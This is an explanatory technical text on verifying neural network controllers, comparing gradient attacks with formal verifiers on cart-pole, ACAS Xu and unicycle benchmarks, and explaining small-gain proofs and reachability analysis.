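| α,β-CROWN, V trained | 10.8 (67.5) | 7.1 (8.9) |
| α,β-CROWN, both trained | 12.5 (78.1) | 8.1 (10.2) |

The headline figure of 78 is the last entry for the disturbed torque, and most of it comes from verifying with α,β-CROWN. Because α,β-CROWN works with the sine and the torque limit directly, the region is 51 times larger for the same controller and the same V. Training then enlarges it by another 52%. In the second experiment the total factor is 10, mainly because the baseline does better there. The baseline takes two seconds, while training and verification together take 32 minutes in the first experiment and almost two hours in the second.

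These ratios are hard to compare across systems because volume grows quickly with dimension. In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues report a region about 150,000 times as large as the previous best for the six-variable drone. Spread evenly over six dimensions, that is a factor of 7.3 in each direction. The pendulum's factor of 78 in two dimensions is 8.8 in each direction, which is a larger improvement by this measure. The drone's region had passed only the PGD test, while α,β-CROWN certified all the pendulum regions in the table except the baseline's, which the LMI certified.

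Each pendulum area includes every combination of angle and velocity that belongs to the four-dimensional certified set for at least one setting of the controller's memory. The region may be smaller if the controller always starts with its memory at zero.

The researchers also compared PGD and α,β-CROWN on the same candidates. Before training, the area that PGD failed to refute and the area that α,β-CROWN certified were both 8.2. After training, they were 13.1 and 12.5 respectively. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to looser bounds on the trained V, which is more complicated than the initial one. A tighter verifier would probably enlarge the certified region by no more than about 5%.

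## Two experiments that compare gradient attacks with verifiers on the same controllers

On the pendulum, the region that PGD failed to refute after training was only about 5% larger than the region that α,β-CROWN certified. The gap was much wider in two other experiments. In one, researchers used attacks and a verifier to measure how strongly two controllers disagree. In the other, they looked for the smallest sensor error that makes a system fail. In both, the size of the gap depended heavily on which attack they used.

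### Scoring controllers by their disagreement

Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, wanted to predict which trained controllers would still work under conditions absent from their training. For each task, they took 16 controllers that all did well under the training conditions and differed only in the random seed used for training. They hypothesized that controllers that have properly learned a task make similar decisions, while the others each go wrong in a different way, so a controller that disagrees strongly with the rest is suspect.

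For two controllers N₁ and N₂ and a box B of inputs, the basic measure is

D(N₁, N₂) = the largest value of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| for any x in B

A controller's disagreement score is the average of D over its pairings with the other controllers. Sixteen controllers make 120 pairs.

To compute D, the researchers join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both. They then use Marabou, a complete verifier, to check whether the outputs can differ by α or more anywhere in the box, and they adjust α by binary search. For example, if D is known to be at most 16, they first check whether the difference can reach 8 and, if it can, whether it can reach 12. They stop once they know D to within 0.5 for one task and 1 for the other two.

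The researchers then discard the controllers with the highest scores, recompute the scores of the rest, and repeat. They try three rules for what to discard each time: the highest-scoring quarter, every controller above the widest gap in the ranking, or whichever of those two removes more.

There were three control tasks. In Cartpole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. It trained on a track reaching 2.4 units either side of the centre, and the box covers positions between 2.4 and 10 units out. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, and the new conditions include a longer valley and a more distant goal. Aurora controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics for each of the last ten time steps. The new conditions for Aurora are badly congested links. The researchers trained one batch of Aurora controllers on episodes of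 50 steps and another on episodes of 400.

Under the new conditions, 11 of the 16 Cartpole controllers did badly, as did 4 Mountain Car controllers, 9 controllers in the first Aurora batch and 5 in the second. When given Marabou's scores, all three rules discarded every one of them.

### Replacing the verifier with an attack

Amir and colleagues then repeated the selection with gradient attacks in place of Marabou. An attack searches for an input where the two outputs differ as much as possible, and the difference it finds is a lower bound on D. As the paper describes them, all three attacks start in the middle of the box. FGSM takes one step from there, and PGD takes many.

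Cartpole and Mountain Car needed a third attack, because the researchers used a different version of D for them. It considers only inputs where both controllers push in the same direction. They find the largest difference where both push right and the largest where both push left, and take the smaller of the two. An attack therefore has to keep both outputs on the required side of zero. Constrained PGD does this with penalties. When neither output may be positive, it maximises

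|N₁(x) − N₂(x)| − λ₁ · max(0, N₁(x)) − λ₂ · max(0, N₂(x))

The penalties vanish when both outputs have the right sign. The attack alternates between adjusting the weights λ₁ and λ₂ and moving x.

The table gives the results for the 120 pairs in each test. "No usable output" means the attack didn't find inputs for both directions of push.

| Controllers | Attack | Same D as verifier | Less precise | No usable output | Rules that kept a bad controller |
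|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 50-step episodes | FGSM | 70 | 50 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Aurora, 50-step episodes | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Aurora, 400-step episodes | FGSM | 111 | 9 | 0 | none |
| Cartpole | Constrained PGD | 56 | 61 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mountain Car | Constrained PGD | 38 | 35 | 47 | 3 of 3 |

For the first Aurora batch, only the widest-gap rule failed, leaving one bad controller among those selected, whichever attack was used. On Cartpole, every rule left at least one bad controller, and usually more.

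The researchers also tried a much simpler method: they fed 1,000 random inputs from the box to every pair and took the largest difference they saw. On the second Aurora batch, this method selected the same controllers as the verifier under two of the three rules. Under the third, it kept one more controller, also a good one. On Cartpole, where constrained PGD had failed under all three rules, it selected only good controllers under each.

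Random sampling did worse elsewhere. On the first Aurora batch, it kept a bad controller under at least one rule. On Mountain Car, the widest-gap rule kept 12 of the 16 controllers. At least two of those 12 must have been bad, because two of the four it discarded were good controllers that the verifier had selected.

### How much of the gap comes from the attack

Amir and colleagues conclude that verification is crucial for their method. A verifier can give an upper bound on D, which no attack can. But the selection needs only a ranking of the controllers, and a ranking can stay the same despite a lot of error in the scores. In the first Aurora batch, FGSM gave the wrong D for 50 pairs, and two of the three rules still selected only good controllers.

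In the same batch, switching from FGSM to PGD, a slightly better attack, cut the number of misses from 50 to 16, so at least 34 of the 50 came from taking a single step and not from using gradients. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 16 an attack stronger than PGD would have removed.

The obvious remedy is to restart the attack from random points. In the one-input example from the beginning, PGD always fails from the centre of the interval but succeeds from a quarter of random starting points. If a fraction p of starting points leads to the largest difference, k independent restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 5% and 100 restarts, that is 0.6%. Restarts don't help if p is one in a billion, which is possible with Aurora's 30 inputs. But we can't tell whether p is large or small from a single run that starts in the middle of the box.

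One hardly needs gradients for Mountain Car. The controller has two inputs, position and velocity, and 80 ReLUs. In over a third of the pairs, neither output was negative for any of the 1,000 random inputs, which is a large part of why sampling did badly. For any one such pair, this suggests that the region where both outputs are negative covers less than about 0.3% of the box. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid would put about 3,000 points in a region of that size, and a computer can evaluate a million inputs to a network this small very quickly. A grid wouldn't prove anything about the points in between, but I would be surprised if it did as badly as constrained PGD, which produced no usable output for 47 pairs.

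The results also depend on the box, which covers a whole operating range. For Mountain Car, that is 3.3 units of position and every speed the researchers expected. An ordinary robustness test uses a small box around one reading, where a network has fewer bends and the gradient at the centre is a better guide. The counts in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often PGD misses in such a test. Carlini and colleagues' experiments on digit classifiers, in which an attack overshot by 12%, are closer to that case, although those networks weren't controllers.

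A match in these counts means agreement only to the precision of the binary search. For Mountain Car that precision is 0.5, while the average D among discarded controllers was 1.39 for good pairs and 2.08 for bad ones. Even exact scores don't guarantee a good selection. When Amir and colleagues formed groups of two good and four bad Mountain Car controllers, the widest-gap rule with Marabou's scores kept at least one bad controller in 35 of 66 groups.

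### The least sensor noise that makes a system fail

Disagreement between two controllers is an open-loop property. In *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024) compared attacks with a verifier on a closed-loop property. They looked for the smallest ε at which perturbing the observation at every time step can drive a system from a given starting state into an unsafe state.

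Their method works for controllers that choose from a short list of actions. An observation perturbation affects the system only through the action the controller picks, so with two actions there are only two possible next states, however many sensor errors are possible. The infinite set of error sequences therefore reduces to a finite tree of action sequences. Over 15 steps, the tree has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 branches.

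At each state in the tree, a verifier called nnenum finds, for each action, the smallest error that makes the controller choose it, again by binary search. This error is zero for the action the controller would choose anyway. The algorithm always continues with the unexplored action that needs the least error, and stops when it reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose a cart fails if the controller pushes right at the second of two steps. Without errors, the controller pushes left both times. An error of 2% makes it push right at the first step, and after that an error of 0.5% is enough to make it push right again. If it pushes left at the first step, it takes an error of 3% to make it push right at the second. The search first follows the error-free pushes and finds no failure. It then tries the 2% branch, adds the 0.5% error and reaches a failure, so it never has to follow the 3% branch. The answer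 is 2%, the larger of the two errors, because the limit applies to each step separately.

For one starting state and a maximum number of steps, the result is exact to within the tolerance of the binary search, 0.01% of each variable's range. Stopping early still gives a certificate, because the search has already ruled out every failure below the current noise level. The method doesn't work for disturbances such as wind, which change the true state directly and so lead to infinitely many next states.

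Krish and colleagues measure errors in the infinity norm after dividing each variable by the width of its range. They tested four systems, and the table gives the lowest noise level they found over many starting states. Multiplying a noise level by the width of a variable's range converts it to physical units.

| System | Actions | Failure | Least noise | In physical units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
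| ACAS Xu | 5 | Aircraft within 500 ft of each other | 0.6% | 385 ft, 2.3° in each angle |
| Dubins Rejoin (formation flying) | 16 | Wingman within 150 ft of the lead aircraft | 7.2% | 72 ft |
| Cart Pole | 2 | Pole tilts beyond 12° or cart leaves the track | 1.6% | 0.08 units, 0.8° |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | Craft lands off the pad or drifts too far sideways | 0.1% | 0.01 units of height |

The paper's abstract describes the noise as under 1% of the sensor range, but this is true only of ACAS Xu and Lunar Lander. The guarantee applies to each starting state separately, so a starting state that the researchers didn't try might need less noise.

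For ACAS Xu they searched backwards, from collisions to safe starting positions, and also tested the sensors one at a time. An error in the direction to the intruder alone has to reach 1.4% of its range, or 5 degrees, to cause a collision, and an error in the intruder's heading alone has to reach 2.3%. An error in distance alone caused no collisions even at 10%, about 6,000 feet. When all three can be wrong at once, 0.63% is enough. A single ε for the whole box doesn't show that the distance sensor matters far less than the other two.

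No failure in any of the four systems came from an error at just one step. In ACAS Xu and Dubins Rejoin, most failing runs needed errors at more than three quarters of the steps.

The researchers also replayed the errors they found for Dubins Rejoin on a version of the controller with continuous actions. The aircraft came close to the collision radius, but no run ended in a collision. The least noise for a controller with 16 actions is therefore not a reliable estimate for the continuous controller it approximates.

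### Three attacks on the Cart Pole controller

Krish and colleagues compared their search with three published attacks on reinforcement-learning policies, over 50 trials in which the least noise was 1.6%. The Strategic Attack uses PGD to change the observation, but only at steps where the controller rates one action much higher than another. The Critical Point Attack uses a model of the system to choose a few consecutive steps to attack. The MDP Attack trains a second neural network to produce the errors that most reduce the controller's reward over the whole run.

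| Method | Lowest noise with any success | Noise at which every trial succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with verifier | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| MDP Attack | 1.65% | 2.5% |
| Critical Point Attack | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Strategic Attack | 14.7% | 23.9% |

Testing this controller with only the Strategic Attack would have overestimated its robustness by a factor of about nine, compared with only 3% for the MDP Attack. All three attacks were run on the same controller with the same kind of noise, so the difference comes entirely from the attacks.

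The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two weaker attacks, because their designers wanted to attack as few steps as possible, not to use the smallest possible errors. Even so, they needed about eight attacked steps, while the tree search found failures with as few as six. The MDP Attack's advantage probably comes mostly from learning from whole runs, whereas the Strategic Attack treats each step separately.

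The 1.6% figure also depends on the 15-step limit. A longer run gives the errors more time to build up, so the least noise can only stay the same or fall. A Cartpole episode in the experiments of Amir and colleagues lasts up to 500 steps, and the tree for a 500-step run would have 2⁵⁰⁰ branches.

### Certificates from random runs

For long runs, researchers can use statistics instead. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, test controllers that a buyer can query but not inspect. They simulate 10,000 runs at each of nine combinations of observation and action noise, and count the runs that don't complete their task or exceed a safety budget. From each count they compute an upper bound on the true probability of failure with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any number of runs. They set the confidence level so that all nine bounds hold together with 90% confidence. A controller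 passes at a given setting if the bound is at most 5%.

If none of the 10,000 runs fails, the bound is about 0.045%. This is strong evidence about noise drawn at random in the same way, but it gives almost no information about the worst case. Suppose a Cart Pole controller fails only if all four readings err in the harmful direction at all 15 steps. Random errors would all line up this way about once in 10¹⁸ runs, so the controller would almost certainly pass the random test, while a good attack might find the failure in seconds.

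GS and colleagues include a test they call adversarial, with noise bounded in the infinity norm. They say it limits each component of the perturbation and needs no access to the network's parameters or gradients, but they don't describe any search for harmful values. The results suggest that the test had no effective search. The table shows failure rates when noise is added only to the observations, for controllers trained with TRPO and a penalty for unsafe behaviour.

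| Simulated robot | No noise | "Adversarial" noise, 0.06 | Uniform random noise, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.8% | 3.1% | 91% |
| Car | 4.6% | 4.7% | 56% |
| Point robot | 2.9% | 2.9% | 25% |

The adversarial noise did far less damage than the random noise. If both used the same units, the box of size 0.06 would contain every uniform perturbation of size 0.05, and a real worst-case search would do at least as much damage. The units probably differ, with 0.05 meaning 5% of each reading's range and 0.06 an amount in the simulator's own units. Either way, a pass in the "adversarial" column is not evidence that the controller withstands the worst perturbation in the box.

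Whether a controller passes can also depend on chance. The car controller failed without noise, with a bound of 5.1%, and passed with "adversarial" observation noise of 0.03, with a bound of 4.9%. The two results differ by 17 failures in 10,000 runs, which is well within random variation.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

An attack and a verifier are comparable only if they search the same set of perturbations for violations of the same property. Amir and colleagues' comparison meets both conditions because Marabou and the attacks maximise the same difference over the same box. The Cart Pole comparison only partly meets the second condition, because all the methods count the same falls as failures but the attacks optimise a different objective. Statistical certificates meet neither condition, because they show that few random perturbations cause a failure rather than that no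 perturbation in the set does.

The norm and the units have to match too, as the 0.05 and 0.06 in the last table show.

The time span has to match as well. Reluplex proved that five ACAS Xu advisories each stay the same for any error up to ε = 0.025 at a single decision. Krish and colleagues found collisions at 0.0063, with almost the same scaling of distances and angles. These results are compatible because Reluplex checked single advisories at five arbitrarily chosen inputs, while Krish and colleagues looked at errors repeated over a whole encounter, in the worst case among many. A reader who saw only the two numbers might conclude that one network was four times as robust as the other.

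The computing budget is the factor researchers most often overlook in these comparisons. Marabou had up to 12 hours for each Aurora query, and each pair needed several queries, whereas FGSM took one gradient step. If one PGD run takes a tenth of a second, an hour allows 36,000 restarts, and it would be more useful to compare the verifier with an attack that had used that many.

When a gap remains after all this, the verifier's counterexample can help explain it. Researchers can start the attack near the counterexample and see whether it gets there. If it does, the attack needed better starting points, and more restarts may close the gap. If it moves away, the problem is the loss function or the step size, and more restarts will not help much.

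## Cart-pole and unicycle controllers under disturbances at every time step

The tree search for the smallest harmful sensor error covered 15 steps, but a real controller can face a new error at every step for as long as it runs. Engineers therefore need guarantees that hold over long runs. For the cart-pole, researchers used a linear model of the physics to prove that the pole stays within a limit forever. For the unicycle, verification tools cover all possible runs under the nonlinear physics, but only for ten seconds.

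### Peak and energy

A disturbance of 0.01 at every step, like the steady wind in the earlier example, has a fixed peak but an energy that keeps growing. Its energy reaches 1 after 10,000 steps, and beyond that point a certificate for all disturbances with an energy of at most 1 doesn't cover it. The same certificate does cover a single error of size 1, a hundred times as large, because an attacker may put all the energy into one step.

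The L1 norm of a system, also called its peak-to-peak gain, is the largest possible ratio of the output's peak to the input's peak. The H∞ norm is the corresponding ratio for the square root of the signal's energy. The ∞ in H∞ refers to a maximum over frequencies. For a linear system with one input and one output, the H∞ norm is the largest factor by which the system amplifies any steady sine wave.

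A small system shows the difference. Let the output be

y[t] = w[t] + w[t−1] − w[t−2]

If each w is at most 1 in size, y can reach 3, when the last three inputs are −1, 1 and 1. The L1 norm is therefore 3, again the sum of the absolute weights. These weights are the system's impulse response, the output that follows a single input of size 1.

The repeating input 1, 0, −1, 0 produces the repeating output 2, 1, −2, −1, so the energy per cycle rises from 2 to 10. No other input raises the energy by a larger factor, so the H∞ norm is √(10/2) = √5, or about 2.24. An engineer who mistook this for the peak gain would expect errors of 0.01 to produce an output of at most 0.022, but they can produce 0.03.

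The two norms can differ by much more. Boyd and Doyle point out in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (1987) that a system can respond weakly at every frequency and still greatly amplify peaks. They also prove that the peak gain is at most 2n + 1 times the H∞ norm, where n is the number of state variables. An H∞ guarantee for a linear loop with four state variables therefore implies a peak guarantee, but one that may be up to nine times weaker. In the other direction, *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) shows that the H∞ norm is at most √m times the peak gain for a system with m outputs.

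The peak gain also takes more work to compute. Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992), in *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, add up the absolute values of the first N terms of the impulse response and bound the rest. If the response fades by 1% per step, about 460 terms account for 99% of the sum, and a slower fade requires more. They knew of no method for which the amount of computation doesn't depend on how slowly the response fades, although such methods exist for the H∞ norm.

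Even two L1 norms may not be comparable. For example, *Robust Adaptive Control of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems with Unmatched Uncertainties* (2020) combines the channels by their Euclidean length, while the usual definition takes the largest entry.

### The small-gain baseline

Wang and colleagues divide the loop into a linear system and a neural network, each of which receives the other's output. The small-gain theorem is the traditional way to analyse such a loop. If the linear system amplifies signal peaks by at most a factor of G and the network by at most γ, one trip around the loop amplifies them by at most Gγ. When Gγ is below 1, the effect of a disturbance shrinks with each trip, and the sum of these effects stays finite.

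Take a loop with one state variable,

x[t+1] = 0.5 x[t] + u[t] + w[t]

that starts at zero, with disturbances of at most 0.1. The impulse response is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2, so the linear part amplifies peaks by 2. If the controller never outputs more than 0.2 times the size of x, the loop gain is 0.4. The disturbance alone can push x to 0.2, and the echoes multiply this by 1/(1 − 0.4), so x never exceeds 0.33.

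Suppose the controller outputs −0.6x but its motor cuts off anything beyond ±0.3. Its gain is 0.6 and the loop gain is 1.2, so the theorem proves nothing. The cut-off doesn't lower the gain, because the gain has to hold for every x, including small values where the cut-off has no effect.

### Guessing bounds until they close

The improved method of Wang and colleagues replaces the gain with a direct bound on the network's output. It guesses a limit on the measurement, has a verifier compute how large the network's output can become within that limit, and feeds this bound and the disturbance through the linear system. If the resulting limit on the measurement is no larger than the guess, the proof is complete. Otherwise the result, increased very slightly, becomes the next guess. In our loop, ignoring the slight increase, this gives:

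| Guessed limit on x | Largest control action | Resulting limit on x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| 0.44 | 0.264 | 0.728 |
| 0.728 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The last row closes, so x stays between −0.8 and 0.8 forever. The proof is by induction over time steps. The state starts at zero, which is within the limit. If x has stayed within 0.8 up to some step, the controller has never output more than 0.3, so x can't exceed 2 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.8 at the next step either. Control theorists call such a set of values positively invariant. Without the cut-off at 0.3, the guesses would grow by a factor approaching 1.2 each round and never close. The algorithm stops without a proof when a bound exceeds the user's limits or after 200 rounds.

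The limit of 0.8 is still far too pessimistic. The calculation lets the control action push x outwards, whereas the actual controller always pushes it back. Wang and colleagues recover this information by splitting the network into a linear part and a remainder. In our loop the linear part is −0.6x, which turns the equation into

x[t+1] = −0.1 x[t] + r[t] + w[t]

where the remainder r is zero as long as x is within ±0.5. The absolute weights 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on add up to 1.11, so x stays within 0.111. That is inside ±0.5, and the proof closes at once with a limit seven times tighter.

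The split is necessary for a cart-pole because the pole falls over without control, which makes the peak gain of the uncontrolled system infinite. Wang and colleagues use a bound-propagation verifier that encloses the network between two linear functions, and the average of the two slopes can serve as the linear part.

They prove that their method succeeds whenever the small-gain baseline does. It also works for networks whose output jumps, such as a controller that rounds its action to a few discrete levels, because the verifier needs only the largest output, not a limit on how quickly the output changes. The method guarantees that the signals stay bounded. It doesn't guarantee that the pole comes to rest, but the pole wouldn't do so under a persistent disturbance anyway. Keeping the state inside an invariant set is an older idea than neural controllers. Lu and Doyle used it in *Attenuation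 of Persistent L∞-Bounded Disturbances for Nonlinear Systems* to study how a nonlinear system can reject such disturbances.

### Certified angles for the cart-pole

Wang and colleagues trained a network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer to balance the pole. Many networks earned a perfect score in training but became unstable when the simulation ran longer, so the researchers changed the reward to favour small deviations and small control actions.

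They then added an error to the measured pole angle at every step, 50 times a second, and left the other three measurements exact. Because only one number is perturbed, the infinity norm, 2-norm and 1-norm of the perturbation are equal at each step. This test therefore differs from one with an energy limit only in that it limits the error's peak over time. The goal is to prove that the true angle never exceeds a limit chosen by the user.

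The paper states all angles in units of 0.014 degrees, the largest error that the baseline could certify. This maximum is the same whatever limit the user sets, because the conditions of the small-gain theorem fail for larger errors. With the user's limit at 50 units, or 0.7 degrees, the improved method certified errors of 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times the baseline's maximum.

A shaft encoder that divides a full turn into 4,096 steps has a rounding error of up to 0.044 degrees. The improved certificate covers this error, but the baseline doesn't. Real encoders also have other errors.

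The factor of 5.3 is specific to that limit on the pole angle. For errors below one unit, both methods give the same answer, which is exact because an attack reaches the certified limit. Wang and colleagues wrote in the first version's abstract that the method "achieves 5 times better result", then softened this to "could achieve" in the published version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2020). The comparison also favours the baseline, because they estimated the network's sensitivity for it by sampling. Sampling can only underestimate the true value, so strictly speaking the baseline's 0.014 degrees isn't certified.

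### Resonance and random testing

To attack the loop, Wang and colleagues ignore the network's nonlinear remainder. The angle at step T is then a weighted sum of all earlier errors, so each worst-case error has the maximum size and the same sign as its weight. Once the linear part is known, these errors can be calculated without a search. The solution is the same as for the linear controller with four inputs, but applied to 2,500 time steps instead of four sensors.

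They compared it with random errors at level 5, or 0.07 degrees:

| Errors | Largest deviation, in units | In degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 million steps | 5.2 | 0.07 |
| Designed attack, 2,500 steps | 31.4 | 0.44 |

The random deviations had a standard deviation of 1.1 units, so the attack's deviation of 31.4 units was about 29 standard deviations. A tester who had watched all million random steps, or five and a half hours of simulated balancing, and extrapolated from the spread would have considered a deviation that large practically impossible.

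The attack works by resonance. A balanced pole sways slightly after a disturbance, like a child on a swing, and pushes that follow the rhythm of the swing add up. Suppose that a single error of size 1 moves the angle k steps later by

0.99ᵏ · cos(2πk/50)

The angle sways with a period of 50 steps, and the sway fades by 1% per step. A constant error of size 1 eventually moves the angle by only 1.1, because pushes from opposite halves of the swing cancel. Independent random errors between −1 and 1 cause a typical deviation of 2.9. An error of size 1 that reverses sign every 25 steps, in time with the sway, moves the angle by 64, or 22 times the typical random deviation.

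Wang and colleagues conclude that even exhaustive random simulation can't certify such a system. They are right, but independent errors are also an especially weak random test, because they almost never form a regular pattern. In the made-up example, an engineer who tried square waves with many different periods would soon find the damaging one. Motor vibration can also produce a regular error at a harmful frequency without any attacker.

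At higher error levels, a gap remains between the deviation the attack achieves and the certified bound. An error of 5.3 units can't cause a deviation of more than 50, and the attack achieved 31.4 at level 5, so the true worst case at 5.3 lies between 31.4 and 50. Both methods probably contribute to the gap, because the attack ignores the remainder of the network, while the certificate allows the remainder to act against the pole at every step.

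### What the linear model leaves out

These results hold for a cart-pole model that Wang and colleagues linearised around the upright position. The linearisation is very accurate at 0.7 degrees, but the certificate doesn't formally cover the original equations unless the proof also bounds the approximation error.

The method can incorporate such a bound. In a second experiment, the researchers treated the physics as unknown and fitted a linear model to simulated runs of 30 steps each with random control actions. To estimate the model's error, they refitted it to 100 resampled versions of the data and took the largest difference in each coefficient. With 100 runs, the certified region was close to the one obtained with the known linear model.

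This error estimate mostly measures the error from having too little data. With enough runs, the refitted models are nearly identical even if no linear model fits the real system. So the agreement between the two certified regions is encouraging, but it doesn't prove anything about the nonlinear cart-pole.

### A unicycle that has to reach its goal

The unicycle is one of 12 benchmarks in ARCH-COMP 2026, the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on. It is a simple model of a car with four state variables: two coordinates on the ground, x₁ and x₂, the heading x₃ and the speed x₄. The controller sets the turning rate and the acceleration every 0.2 seconds, and a disturbance w of at most 0.0001 changes the acceleration:

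rate of change of x₄ = u₁ + w

The car has to get from anywhere in the starting box into the goal box within 10 seconds, which allows 50 decisions.

| Variable | Starting box | Goal box |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9.5 to 9.55 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | −4.5 to −4.45 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Heading | 2.1 to 2.11 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Speed | 1.5 to 1.51 | −0.3 to 0.3 |

The unicycle's disturbance is so small that it hardly affects the problem. Without any correction from the controller, it could change the speed by at most 0.001 and the position by at most 0.005 over ten seconds. A difference of 0.01 in the starting speed changes the position by 0.1 in the same time, twenty times as much. A proof for the unicycle therefore mainly covers variation within the starting box, and is not evidence that the controller could withstand a disturbance of practical size.

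The controller is a network with 500 hidden neurons, trained to imitate a model predictive controller, which plans ahead at every step by solving an optimisation problem. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) explains that imitation creates a persistent disturbance because the network's action differs slightly from the predictive controller's at each step. If this difference provably stays within a set bound, and the predictive controller is designed to tolerate any input disturbance within that bound, the predictive controller's safety guarantee also holds for the network.

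### Reachability analysis and growing enclosures

The tools in the competition use reachability analysis, which computes every state a system can reach from a given starting set. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute for a nonlinear system with a neural network, so a tool encloses it in a simpler shape, uses that shape as the starting set for the next step, and repeats. Li and colleagues call the resulting sequence a forward reachable tube. The unicycle passes if its enclosure lies entirely inside the goal box at some time within the ten seconds. For a safety requirement, no enclosure may touch the unsafe region.

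Enclosures are sound but tend to grow, for two reasons. The first, called the wrapping effect, is that the simple shape doesn't exactly fit the true set of states. Suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees, and the tool encloses the result in an upright box, which has to be √2 times as wide as the square. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps can make the growth worse. If the same full turn takes 50 steps, the box ends up about 258 times as wide.

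The enclosure also grows when the tool forgets that the action depends on the state. Take the loop

x[t+1] = x[t] + u[t], with u = −0.5x

and let x start between −1 and 1. The true range halves at every step. A tool that records only that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its range grows to ±1.5. After ten steps the true range is ±0.001 and the enclosure is ±58.

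The competition tools reduce both kinds of growth by describing the sets better. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which generalise zonotopes (symmetric shapes with flat sides) to allow curved sides. A rotated zonotope is still a zonotope, so rotation alone causes no growth. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach track the physical state with Taylor models, which describe each state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error interval. This lets x − 0.5x simplify to 0.5x, so the range shrinks as it should. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, also combines the polynomials with linear bounds on the network.

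*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes another remedy. The tool writes the equations for several steps into one mixed-integer problem and encloses only the final result in a box. This "symbolic" analysis avoids the intermediate boxes, but the problem grows with each step it includes.

A tool can also split the starting set and follow each piece separately, since smaller sets produce smaller errors. JuliaReach split the unicycle's starting box into 21 pieces. The analysis needed high precision because the car reached the goal only at the last moment in simulations.

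### Results on the 12 benchmarks

Three of the four tools proved that the unicycle reaches its goal: JuliaReach in 7.1 seconds, CORA in 8.0 and CROWN-Reach in 10.5, all on the same hardware. The fourth, immrax, has no result for this benchmark.

JuliaReach proved a slightly weaker statement because it models the disturbance as an unknown constant between −0.0001 and 0.0001, so the proof doesn't cover disturbances that change over time. In the swaying example, a constant error moved the angle by 1.1 and a well-timed one moved it by 64, so this simplification could hide a serious failure in other systems. It probably makes no difference for the unicycle, where the disturbance is negligible. Sasaki and colleagues mention the simplification only for JuliaReach.

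The table summarises all 12 benchmarks. "Violated" means that the tools found a run that breaks the requirement.

| Benchmark | State variables | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | Proved by all four tools |
| TORA, a cart with a rotating weight | 4 | Stay in a box, or reach one; three controllers | Proved by three tools; immrax proved two of three cases |
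| Unicycle | 4 | Reach the goal within 10 s | Proved by three tools |
| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | Avoid a near mid-air collision | Proved for slow initial descent, violated for faster descent |
| Single pendulum | 2 | Keep the angle in range from 0.5 s to 1 s | Proved by three tools, violated in immrax's version |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Stay in a box; two controllers | One proved by two tools, the other violated |
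| Airplane | 12 | Keep sideways position and angles in range | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | Avoid an unsafe set | Proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | Reach and hold an altitude | Proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Stay below a speed limit that depends on distance | Not solved |
| Navigation | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal; two controllers | Both proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
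| Cart-pole | 4 | Come almost to rest after 8 s | Proved by CORA for a smaller starting box only |

The unicycle is the only benchmark with a continuous disturbance. VerticalCAS is the next closest, because the pilot may choose among several accelerations after most advisories. The tools simplified this by always using either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. A good result in this competition is therefore mostly evidence about ranges of starting states.

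The tools look for violations by trying individual runs. CORA simulates random runs, and if one breaks the requirement, it confirms the violation by enclosing that run, since rounding and time steps make an ordinary simulation inexact. CROWN-Reach also samples starting states. JuliaReach picks one starting point and encloses the run from there. For the airplane, it used the corner of the starting box where every coordinate is at its upper limit, and the violation appeared within seven control periods. None of these searches follows a gradient, and they could miss a failure that requires a rare combination of starting values. A successful proof would rule out such a failure, but when the tools find neither a violation nor a proof, as with docking, it remains unknown whether the requirement holds.

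The names of the double pendulum's controllers can mislead, because the two had different requirements. The "more robust" controller had to stay within ±1.5 in every coordinate and violated that requirement, while the "less robust" one was allowed to range from −1.7 to 2 and stayed within those limits.

In immrax's version of the benchmarks, the network updates its action continuously instead of holding it fixed between updates. The single pendulum meets its requirement when the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds but fails it when the updates are continuous, so the two verdicts apply to different systems. For attitude control, the competition's results table lists a violation for immrax, but the accompanying text describes a proof.

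The training method strongly affected how long the proofs took. CORA took 412 seconds for the navigation controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.3 seconds for the one trained on whole sets of states. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively.

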